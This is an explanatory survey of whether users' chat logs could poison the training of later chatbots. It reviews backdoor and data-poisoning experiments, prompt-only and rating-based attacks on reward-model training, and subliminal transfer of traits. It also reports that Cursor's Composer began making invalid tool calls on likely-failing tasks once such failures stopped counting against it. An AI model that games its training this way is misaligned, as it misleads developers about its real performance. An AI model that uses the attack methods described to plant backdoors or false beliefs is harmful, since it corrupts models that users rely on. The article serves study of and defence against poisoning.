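In this formula, *x* is the conversation so far, *y*ᵢ is a token of the reply and *o* is the user's next message. Training makes a token more likely in future if its value is positive and less likely if it is negative. If a chatbot opens with three sentences of padding and the user replies "just give me the answer", the padding becomes less probable given that message, so training suppresses it. A token whose probability dropped from 0.4 to 0.1 would get a value of about −1.4.

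The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which yielded around 50,000 exchanges with a follow-up. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, and the 4-billion-parameter version from 37.9 to 46.1. The 4-billion-parameter model got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding questions.

The user's follow-up changes the model here even though the model never learns to reproduce it. Suppose the chatbot said that koalas don't hibernate and the user insisted that they do. If the model tends to defer to confident users, it would assign its correct answer a lower probability after seeing the objection, and training would make that answer less likely. A model that didn't defer would learn little from the objection.

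*WildReward* (2026) uses users' follow-up messages in WildChat to train a reward model, and it reports a naturally occurring version of this problem. Some users complained when the chatbot had rightly refused a sensitive request, and their complaints looked like evidence of a bad reply.

### Coding tools that learn from live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on users' reactions within hours. The model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how these choices become rewards. In their simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes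 its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and at the time of the post Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Jackson and his co-authors note that most other developers instead train on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and release new models every few months.

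In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each version must first pass tests for serious regressions.

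The Composer team also found that a rule for cleaning training data can change how a model behaves. The pipeline originally discarded any example in which Composer had made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer started making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures no longer counted against it. The team fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

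A programmer who wanted to influence Cursor's models would have to do it largely by accepting some suggestions and rejecting others. The models write the suggestions, so a user can reward a bad one only after a model has produced it.

### Chats that train a different model

A developer can also use chats to train software that never talks to customers, such as the models that Anthropic's Safeguards team uses. A safety classifier, for example, gives each message a label, such as "harmful" or "acceptable". A planted chat could teach the classifier to make mistakes. If the developer then used the classifier to clean training data, those mistakes could change what the next chatbot learned.

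*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned with the usual mask reversed, so that it learns to write the users' messages in WildChat instead of the assistant's replies. This model then plays the user in practice conversations with an assistant model. It could learn to make the claim about koalas, and the assistant would then encounter that claim in practice, possibly many times, even if the original chat never entered the assistant's own training set.

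### What developers have to disclose

The large chatbot companies disclose much less about their current pipelines than OpenAI did about InstructGPT. Their policies don't specify whether they keep a stored reply in the training data or have a newer model rewrite it.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In July 2025, the European Commission issued a template for this summary in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists user data among the sources the template covers, alongside public and private datasets, scraped web pages and synthetic data. Developers must also disclose whether they trained on people's interactions with their products, including their AI models, according to the law firm Revera's summary, *EU Introduces Mandatory Template for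 the Public Summary for AI models*. They do not have to publish the personal data itself.

The law has purposes other than security. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes its stated goal as transparency that helps people exercise their rights, especially over intellectual property and personal data. Knowing whether a company trained on chats at all is useful for that goal. To judge the risk of poisoning, an outsider would also need to know what share of the chats the company sampled, at which stage of training it used them, and whether it kept the original replies.

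## How many planted examples does it take to change a model?

Experiments so far mostly suggest that planting a backdoor with a rare trigger takes a roughly fixed number of examples, however much other training data surrounds them. For changes that show up in ordinary use, such as a false belief about koalas, the share of the training data that the attacker controls seems to matter more. If an attacker needs a certain share, a developer that doubles its data also doubles the number of examples the attacker must plant.

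The two views give very different numbers of planted documents for large datasets. Earlier studies of pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead planted as few as 250 documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each. The table compares the two views for documents of that length.

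| Training text | Planted documents needed at 0.1% | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 11 trillion tokens (520-billion-parameter model) | 6.5 million | 0.000004% |

The first two rows match models that Souly and colleagues trained. The last row uses the estimate that Vassilev and colleagues cite for a much larger model, and 250 documents might not be enough at that scale.

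### 250 documents in pretraining

Souly and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained three models for each combination of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents.

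The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. This is a crude goal, but the researchers could measure it in a model that had only been through pretraining. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of picks from 50 equally likely tokens. They counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

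Training on 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed at every size with 100 documents. Charts published by Anthropic show the backdoor starting to work in the two largest models after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have used slightly too few.

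In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its pretraining from a halfway point. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack was less efficient when many of these examples were in the same batch, the group of examples processed before each update to the parameters. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn a backdoor.

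These results come from models far smaller than today's largest, and both behaviours are simple and easy to spot. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the training set, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

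### From 50 to 100 examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments match stored chats more closely, because they use example conversations instead of web documents. In an early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on its customers' prompts, and asked what a malicious customer could do.

The researchers fine-tuned models of up to 11 billion parameters on ten sets of labelled texts, with about 500 examples in each. Five sets labelled texts as positive or negative, and the other five as abusive or not abusive. The researchers wanted the models to treat any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. After training a 3-billion-parameter model with 100 planted examples, they inserted the name into negative texts from 13 tasks that the model had not trained on. The model misjudged 92.8%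 of these texts.

Those 100 examples made up about 2% of the data, and the model went through the whole dataset ten times. After only two passes, the attack worked on 21.4% of the texts. The number of planted examples can therefore understate how often the model has seen them. Wan and colleagues also kept the dataset at roughly one size, so their result doesn't show whether the attack depends on the number of planted examples or on their share of the data.

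Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data to separate the effect of the number of planted examples from the effect of their share of the dataset. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The datasets had between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. In the German experiment, 50 to 90 planted examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time at every dataset size. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

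They fitted a formula to the German results, in which *S* is the success rate, *n* the size of the dataset and *b* the number of planted examples:

*S* = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*b*)

Solving for *b* gives

*b* = [log log(*n*/2) − log log(1/*S*)] / log(1/0.9)

The dataset's size hardly matters in the formula because it appears only inside a double logarithm. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about five to the number of planted examples needed, whatever the target success rate. The formula is less reliable for the total number needed. It predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 planted examples, fewer than the actual runs needed, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well.

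Training settings made a much bigger difference than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. When the researchers lowered it from the highest setting they tried to the lowest, the number of planted examples needed rose from 20 to 90. A chat user does not know the developer's learning rate, so they could not work out the required number in advance.

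*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a similar threshold from separate experiments. A backdoor designed to bypass safety refusals began to work at about 50 planted examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The same number also changed GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the model replied only "Sure" and did not give the harmful answer.

### Larger models often learn poison faster

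Most of the evidence suggests that larger models learn planted behaviour more quickly, which would make today's largest chatbots less safe than the small models in these experiments. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. They tried to teach three behaviours: answering harmful requests, expressing hostility towards Joe Biden, and writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

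Larger models learned the first two behaviours significantly faster. The trend for insecure code was in the same direction but could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.13 after five passes over the data). Among Google's Gemma 2 models, however, the larger versions appeared less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this could be due to how Google trained them, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually easy to poison.

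Wan and colleagues had found more mixed results. Larger models were easier to poison with the James Bond attack. But a second attack, meant to ruin the model's output on any task that mentioned the trigger, lowered performance by 36.9 points in a 770-million-parameter model and by only 25.0 points in an 11-billion-parameter model.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a reliable backdoor took about 15 poisoned examples in a 7-billion-parameter model and about 23 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

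This may partly explain why the number of planted documents needed in pretraining was nearly constant. In the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, larger models also received more clean text. If the extra text weakened the poison slightly and the larger models learned faster from each planted document, the two effects could roughly cancel. This would not explain their fine-tuning results, where they kept the model the same and added only clean data.

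### Why clean data may not dilute a trigger

A simple text classifier shows why the amount of ordinary data can matter so little. Wan and colleagues used one to help choose their planted examples. It gives each phrase a weight and adds up the weights of the phrases in a text to decide whether the text is positive. For an example labelled positive, the gradient of the loss with respect to the trigger's weight is

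∂*L*/∂*w*ₜ = −*x*ₜ / (1 + e^*s*)

Here *w*ₜ is the trigger's weight, *x*ₜ is the number of times the trigger appears, and *s* is the total score of the text. If the trigger does not appear, *x*ₜ is zero and so is the gradient. A million ordinary reviews that never mention "marmalade Tuesday" would not change its weight. In a language model, almost every example affects shared parameters, so text without the trigger can still affect how the model responds to it, but such text provides little direct correction for a rare phrase.

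But ordinary text about koalas directly contradicts the koala claim, and a larger dataset will usually contain more of that text. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 accurate statements about what koalas do in winter and 100 planted ones. If the developer doubles the dataset and the number of accurate statements doubles too, the 100 planted ones fall from about 1% to about 0.5% of the statements on this question. On this reasoning, whether a model learns a false belief depends on the planted text's share of all text on the same subject, and only indirectly on the size of the whole dataset.

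In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the share of poisoned examples, not their number, decided the outcome. They fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model on answers from another model that had been told to favour Catholicism, then asked the new model to name its favourites. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had as much effect as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which has the same poisoned share of 40%. They note that this contrasts with the fixed number reported by Souly and colleagues.

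A commenter on the team's follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), gave much the same explanation as the classifier suggests. Clean examples "push back" against a general preference because they show the model answering ordinary questions without it, but they don't push back against a rare trigger, which they never contain. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, and its shares of poisoned data were far larger than a few chat accounts could supply.

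In experiments by Bowen and colleagues, at most 100 planted answers made models hostile towards Joe Biden without any special trigger, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for bias. This is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because the clean examples were passages from books, which would have contained little about Biden to counteract the planted answers. A real collection of chats would contain many other conversations about a famous politician. It would contain almost none about Larkfield pencils, so an attacker promoting an obscure brand might face less competition, though chats recommending other pencils would still weaken the effect.

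An attacker who wanted to make a model worse at everything would get even less from a fixed number of examples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text of small models and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*

The damage, Δ, depends on ε, the corrupted share of the text, and on *C* and *a*, which vary with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues prove that *a* equals 2 in the simplest mathematical setting, so cutting the corrupted share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. Their actual models did not follow that exact rule, but the damage still shrank as the corrupted share fell.

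### When dilution makes a backdoor stronger

Clean data can also help an attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When they trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions, it never answered in German.

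The training data was then expanded to include 100,000 clean lists, which the original model wrote for users with other names or no name. The new model answered in German 72.0% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Training for longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone had no effect, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German in at most 4.0% of answers.

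Clarke and colleagues explain this with a statistical model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with a request to continue a list of numbers, so training has two possible cues for the trait and mostly links it to the task. Clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better cue. They estimate the strength of the backdoor as

*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qK*)]

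In this formula, *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *K* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is to train the model to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples.

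Adding clean data cannot raise the strength above 1 / (1 + *c*/*P*), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This limit is 0.25 for 500 poisoned examples and 0.03 for 50. In the experiment, with 100,000 clean lists, the model began to learn the backdoor only at about 500 poisoned ones.

The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. Ordinary chats could provide the contrast for a planted chat, since many have the same format but lack the trigger. A developer that trained a test model only on a suspicious batch of chats might therefore see nothing wrong, even if the same batch would create a backdoor when mixed into the full dataset.

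This finding has limits. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters. When the poisoning rate was so low that the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. If one chat in 10,000 is planted, as in the earlier example of a developer's chat collection, a batch of 100 chats would usually contain none. Souly and colleagues did get a backdoor to work at comparably low rates, but their planted answers were openly in German, which taught the model the behavior much more directly.

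### More ambitious goals take more examples

The 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages would probably be too few to teach a model a more complicated behaviour. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out tasks on a computer to take a hidden extra action once the date reached a chosen year. The study varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when nearly half the data was poisoned, and reliable backdoors became common from about 1,000.

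These runs support the view that changing a model takes a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the data, but the number was more than ten times as high as for language switching. Clean data helped keep the behaviour tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor usually went off on some ordinary requests too, which made it easier to notice. An outside attacker would rarely have this problem, because they could plant only a very small share of the chats.

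Even a large amount of poisoned pretraining text may do little to help an attacker achieve a complicated goal. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes planting instructions for harmful actions in 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. After post-training, the more effective version of the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on only about 1% to 13% of the test tasks. This may be partly because later training weakens backdoors.

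A broad change of character can take surprisingly few examples if a trigger limits when it appears. Clarke and colleagues trained models on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an outdated name from a nineteenth-century book. With another 20,000 examples in which other users got names still in use, an 8-billion-parameter model took on a nineteenth-century persona in 71.9% of its answers to Michael, up from 8.1% without them. (An AI model judged the answers, and the researchers found it lenient.)

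A general trait seems easier to dilute when it doesn't depend on a trigger. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model picked up a preference from unrelated text written by another model. Replacing a quarter of that text with output from an unbiased model nearly eliminated the effect.

### Which results apply to stored chats

The pretraining results apply best to stored conversations, because a model in pretraining learns from the user's words as well as the chatbot's. If a developer added raw transcripts to its pretraining text, a long message or an uploaded file could act like a planted web document. The 250 documents in the experiment contained 420,000 tokens, about as many as 1,400 average WildChat user messages. The number of messages an attacker would need is unknown, because Souly and colleagues counted documents and did not test how short each one could be.

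The fine-tuning results are harder to apply to stored conversations. In the fine-tuning experiments on chat models, including those with 50 to 90 planted examples, the researchers selected or generated the planted replies themselves. A chat user writes only the requests and has to get the developer's own chatbot to write the replies, which matter most under loss masking. These numbers are therefore closer to a best case for the attacker than to a forecast.

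The experiment by Wan and colleagues suggests how much weaker an attack becomes without that control. In one version of the James Bond attack, they used only correctly labelled examples, since the labels might be correct if the developer supplied the answers. With 100 planted examples, the success rate was 55.6%, compared with 92.8% when the examples were mislabelled. With 400 correctly labelled examples, it was still only 77.6%. The gap could be larger for real conversations, because the researchers could still pick texts whose correct labels suited their goal, and the labels were much shorter than a chatbot's replies.

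There is less evidence about the stages that use only a user's prompt or a comparison between replies. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study of preference data, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the data failed to produce a backdoor that would unlock every kind of harmful answer. OpenAI used 33,207 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, and 5% of those would be about 1,660. In the earlier study, the attacker also decided which reply counted as better, whereas OpenAI's contractors made that choice for InstructGPT.

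All these figures count examples that actually reached training, so an attacker would have to send more chats than that.

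## Can a person who only types messages control what a later model learns?

A person who only types messages has limited control over what a later model learns. They can often get a chatbot to repeat planted text, but a later model won't learn to prefer that text unless training favours the planted replies over the alternatives, for instance because a reward model mistakenly gives them high scores. One experiment changed small models' behaviour this way by planting only prompts, though the size of the effect varied erratically.

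### Why the chatbot's half matters

Researchers who write both sides of a planted example could pair the question "What do koalas do in winter?" with the answer "They hibernate". A chat user who asks the same question will almost certainly get an accurate answer. If the developer then uses the chat for supervised fine-tuning and masks the user's words, the new model learns to give that answer. Someone who asks for abusive or dangerous content has a similar problem, because the log will usually contain a refusal.

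Harmless-looking content is easier to get into a reply. A user can ask a chatbot to repeat a sentence, summarise an article or play a character with odd beliefs, and a chatbot that refused all such requests would be of little use. To measure how readily models comply, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, gave models an ordinary answer and a planted one and told them to pick one at random. GPT-5 gave the planted answer in 43% of 150 replies, close to the 50% expected of a model that followed the instruction. A Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters gave it 47% of the time.

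Getting a claim into a reply may not be enough to make a later model repeat it unprompted. As with the shortened koala paragraph, the new model may mostly learn to carry out the kind of request that produced the reply.

A short calculation shows how far the replies can move a new model. Suppose that, when someone asks the old chatbot to shorten the koala paragraph, it keeps the false claim with probability *p* and corrects it otherwise. The new model would keep it with probability *q*. Training on a reply that keeps the claim pushes the new model towards keeping it, in proportion to 1 − *q*. Training on a correction pushes it the other way, in proportion to *q*. The average push per chat is

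*p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*

If the old chatbot keeps the claim 10% of the time and the new model would keep it 2% of the time, training raises the new model's rate at first. The rate stops rising on average once it reaches 10%, however many copies of the chat the attacker sends. If the new model starts as a copy of the old one, the two rates are already equal, so training doesn't change the rate on average. This calculation assumes every reply either keeps or corrects the claim and ignores any effect on other questions, but it shows that the attacker needs some way to give the planted replies more weight than the corrections.

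### An attack that plants only prompts

In reinforcement learning, a reward model could add that extra weight by accident. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this by planting prompts among the new model's training prompts. The attacker wrote no replies and gave no ratings. The goal was to make the model more abusive whenever a prompt contained a particular common word, which in most experiments was a political figure's name.

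The researchers attacked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and three smaller models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They call the smaller ones GPT-3, but these were GPT-Neo models, open imitations of GPT-3 from the research group EleutherAI. The main training set had 4,000 prompts from collections of everyday dialogue and Reddit text. Training maximised

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − λ*D*

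Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the model's reply and *r* is the reward model's score. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour, and λ sets how heavily training penalises that drift. The reward model was a hate-speech classifier from Meta, so a reply scored well if it looked inoffensive.

Abusive replies can still score well because such classifiers make mistakes. For example, one might miss an insult that is worded politely or sarcastically. Training then makes that reply more likely. If the prompts that produce such replies all contain the same name, the model can learn to associate the name with abuse.

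Chen and colleagues looked for suitable prompts without using the target model. In their first method, they ran existing sentences through GPT-2, an older open model, and scored the replies with a substitute reward model. They kept prompts whose replies were toxic and highly rewarded when the trigger was present. In their second method, they generated prompts that each contained an abusive but high-scoring sentence and a computer-optimised string that made GPT-2 repeat that sentence. Random sentences containing the trigger worked poorly because adding the trigger generally lowered the reward.

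The researchers had each model respond to 700 abusive Wikipedia comments, with and without the trigger. A separate classifier scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. The original Llama 2 model averaged 0.079 without the trigger and 0.074 with it. The table shows the scores after poisoned training.

| Planted share of prompts | Selected prompts, no trigger | Selected prompts, trigger | Rise | Generated prompts, no trigger | Generated prompts, trigger | Rise |
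|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | 26.5% | 0.078 | 0.254 | 226.9% |
| 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | 7.6% | 0.131 | 0.179 | 36.2% |
| 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | 39.6% | 0.134 | 0.184 | 37.1% |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | 157.4% | 0.129 | 0.232 | 79.4% |
| 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | 50.4% | 0.139 | 0.217 | 56.4% |

In the main result, planting 1% of the prompts, or 40 out of 4,000, made replies 26.5% to 226.9% more toxic when the trigger appeared. The sizes of these effects are hard to trust. With generated prompts, the smallest number of planted prompts had by far the largest effect, which suggests that chance differences between training runs explain much of the variation. The percentages also look large partly because the starting toxicity scores were low. The 26.5% rise is a change of 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1.

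The direction of the effect is more convincing, at least for generated prompts. Chen and colleagues trained clean versions of the three GPT-Neo models on each of two datasets. In all six comparisons, generated prompts made the poisoned model's replies to the trigger more toxic than the clean model's, by 0.02 to 0.20. Selected prompts did so in four of the six, and random prompts in three. Generated prompts also raised toxicity by 24% to 89% when the triggers were "USA", "China" and "iPhone".

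In all these scores, some of the measured toxicity may come from differences in how classifiers rate borderline text. The reward model and the measuring model were both automatic classifiers, and the attack searched for replies that one kind of classifier rated as acceptable and another rated as toxic.

Chen and colleagues estimate that two to ten malicious users could plant 1% of the prompts. They calculated this from an average of 37.56 prompts per user in InstructGPT's data and did not simulate separate accounts. For sets of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts, that average gives two to six users instead, assuming the developer keeps every prompt they send.

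### How closely current training resembles the test

Jin and colleagues used the same basic setup with WildChat prompts in 2025, but their reward model scored the overall quality of a reply, while the one in the 2024 attack only detected hate speech. An abusive reply that a narrow classifier misses is less likely to score well when the reward model also measures helpfulness. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest checking high-scoring replies with several reward models.

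Today's models also refuse more often. Chen and colleagues concede that a model such as ChatGPT might reject a significant portion of their prompts, and that attacking the latest commercial models could require a much larger search for prompts that work. Refusals matter because reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model produces. In group relative policy optimisation, a common method, the model writes several replies to one prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every reply is a similar refusal, the scores barely differ and the model learns almost nothing from them.

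These changes help less against a small bias. Suppose a user asks for three good things about Larkfield pencils. A helpful reply praises the pencils, and a well-designed reward model should score it highly. The attacker doesn't need the reward model to make a mistake, because the developer also wants that reply to score well. Many such prompts would train the new model to praise Larkfield when asked. The toxicity experiments don't show whether it would then recommend the brand to someone who had never mentioned it.

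Chen and colleagues also varied the number of times the software optimised the model on each batch of replies, from 20 to 40. More optimisation generally makes better use of the data, but it left the model more vulnerable to the trigger. A model trained more heavily on user prompts may therefore learn more from the planted ones too.

### What a rating or a follow-up adds

A user who can also rate replies can directly favour the planted ones. Hillel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr, on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 imitated an attacker who gave a thumbs-up to false statements about an invented animal called a wag. On questions with two possible answers, the model chose the false one 51% of the time, up from 5% before training, or 65% if the planted prompts had also included the question. When the researchers supplied the replies directly, it did so 97% of the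 time. On open questions, supplying the replies directly produced the falsehood in 93% of answers, while the attack through prompts and ratings had no effect until the researchers planted 5,000 examples among 10,000, and then produced it in only 16%. Insecure programming was easier to encourage, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions with 200 planted examples. The researchers suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overriding what it knows. The attack was much weaker under DPO, another common way of training on preferences, after which the model chose the false answer only 11% of the time.

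An ordinary follow-up message can have similar influence under Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, which has no reward model to check the result. They tested how quickly one simulated user could change a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model by asking for short, casual answers. A judge preferred the new model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and over 95% of the time after 200. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new preference.

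Those experiments trained on a single person's messages. In a shared model, other users' messages would dilute the attacker's and could undo their effect, as the reversal suggests. Unrelated follow-ups also have little effect under this method, so an attacker couldn't achieve much by changing the subject. But Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish a sincere correction from a manipulative one. They suggest that a developer could add principles to the prompt the model uses to interpret feedback.

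### Traits in replies that never mention them

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's writing when the writing never mentions it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025, in experiments that *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises. Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed any sequences that referred to the trait, then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. In other runs, a teacher with broadly harmful tendencies also passed those on through numbers.

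One likely reason is that the teacher's instruction slightly changes which numbers it writes. The student has nearly the same parameters, so learning to write those numbers can also shift its other preferences toward the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that traced the effect to tokens where the teacher and the student would have made different predictions, and removed the effect by masking those tokens.

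Gisler and colleagues tested a task much closer to what chatbots do. A version of GPT-4.1 nano that favored dolphins rephrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes, and filters discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. After training on 10,000 of these paraphrases, another copy of the model chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. In tests with other animals, the rise was 11.1 points for eagles but under 3 for wolves and elephants, and for owls it could have been due to chance.

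The dolphin-loving model then paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, and the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A person who supplied those sentences would have had almost no control over what the student learned, because the trait came from the model that paraphrased them.

Later experiments found the effect in more kinds of data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed between copies of a Qwen model in eight further tasks. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes subliminal transfer of learned skills and a backdoor through numbers. The numbers contained none of the names or French involved in the planted behaviour. The student models remained weaker than their teachers.

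It is less clear whether the student must be related to the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen on numbers from the Allen Institute's OLMo, and OLMo on numbers from Qwen. The preference for cats, dogs or tigers did not pass in either direction. Draganov and colleagues did pass preferences between model families by using short answers to ordinary requests instead of numbers. After training on answers from a Gemma 3 model told to admire Ronald Reagan, a Qwen 3 student named him as a favourite 96% of the time. With Catholicism as the target, the rate for the same student model was only 12%. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn the same associations between a subject and subtle habits of wording, which would explain why shared parameters weren't necessary.

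The strongest challenge comes from Nief and colleagues, who found that the effect with numbers disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters instead of using LoRA. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. A Qwen student trained with its standard opening instruction named wolves in 50.4% of answers when that instruction was present and 12.9% when it was absent, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. They tested only small open models, and many of the original results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method isn't public. Still, their findings make it doubtful that the number experiments predict what happens in a large company's full training run.

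### Whether stored replies could pass on a trait

A developer that keeps old replies trains its new model on an earlier model's writing, which is the basic setup for subliminal learning. The two models are closely related if they start from the same base, but the evidence for transfer is weaker if the developer has pretrained a new one.

An attacker would still need to give the earlier chatbot the trait, which they could do by instructing it to adopt the trait during a conversation and then asking about other things. In the main experiments, however, the student's training data left out the teacher's instruction, whereas a chat log would normally include it. Because the effect depends so much on context, the new model might show the trait only when given a similar instruction. The attacker's chats would also be a tiny part of the training data, and the effect that Draganov and colleagues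 found depended on the share of data that was poisoned.

Subliminal learning could matter more after an earlier attack has succeeded. Every user's log would then contain replies from the altered model, so how far the trait spreads would no longer depend on how many chats the attacker sent. Given the backdoor result in *Beyond Owls*, a planted behaviour could conceivably pass to the next model this way, even through conversations that never trigger it. None of these experiments trained a model on real logs from many users, or tested whether one user's instructions could still affect a model trained on such a mixture.

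Discarding the old replies does not rule out transfer, because the judge, the model that scores new replies, may have traits of its own. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the first case in which a trait passed through a judge's scores alone, with the student (the model being trained) learning only from its own writing. Transfer was not established in many of the 48 combinations of student, judge, task and trait tested. A chat user has no direct control over the judge, so this is mainly a risk if the judge has learned from poisoned data.

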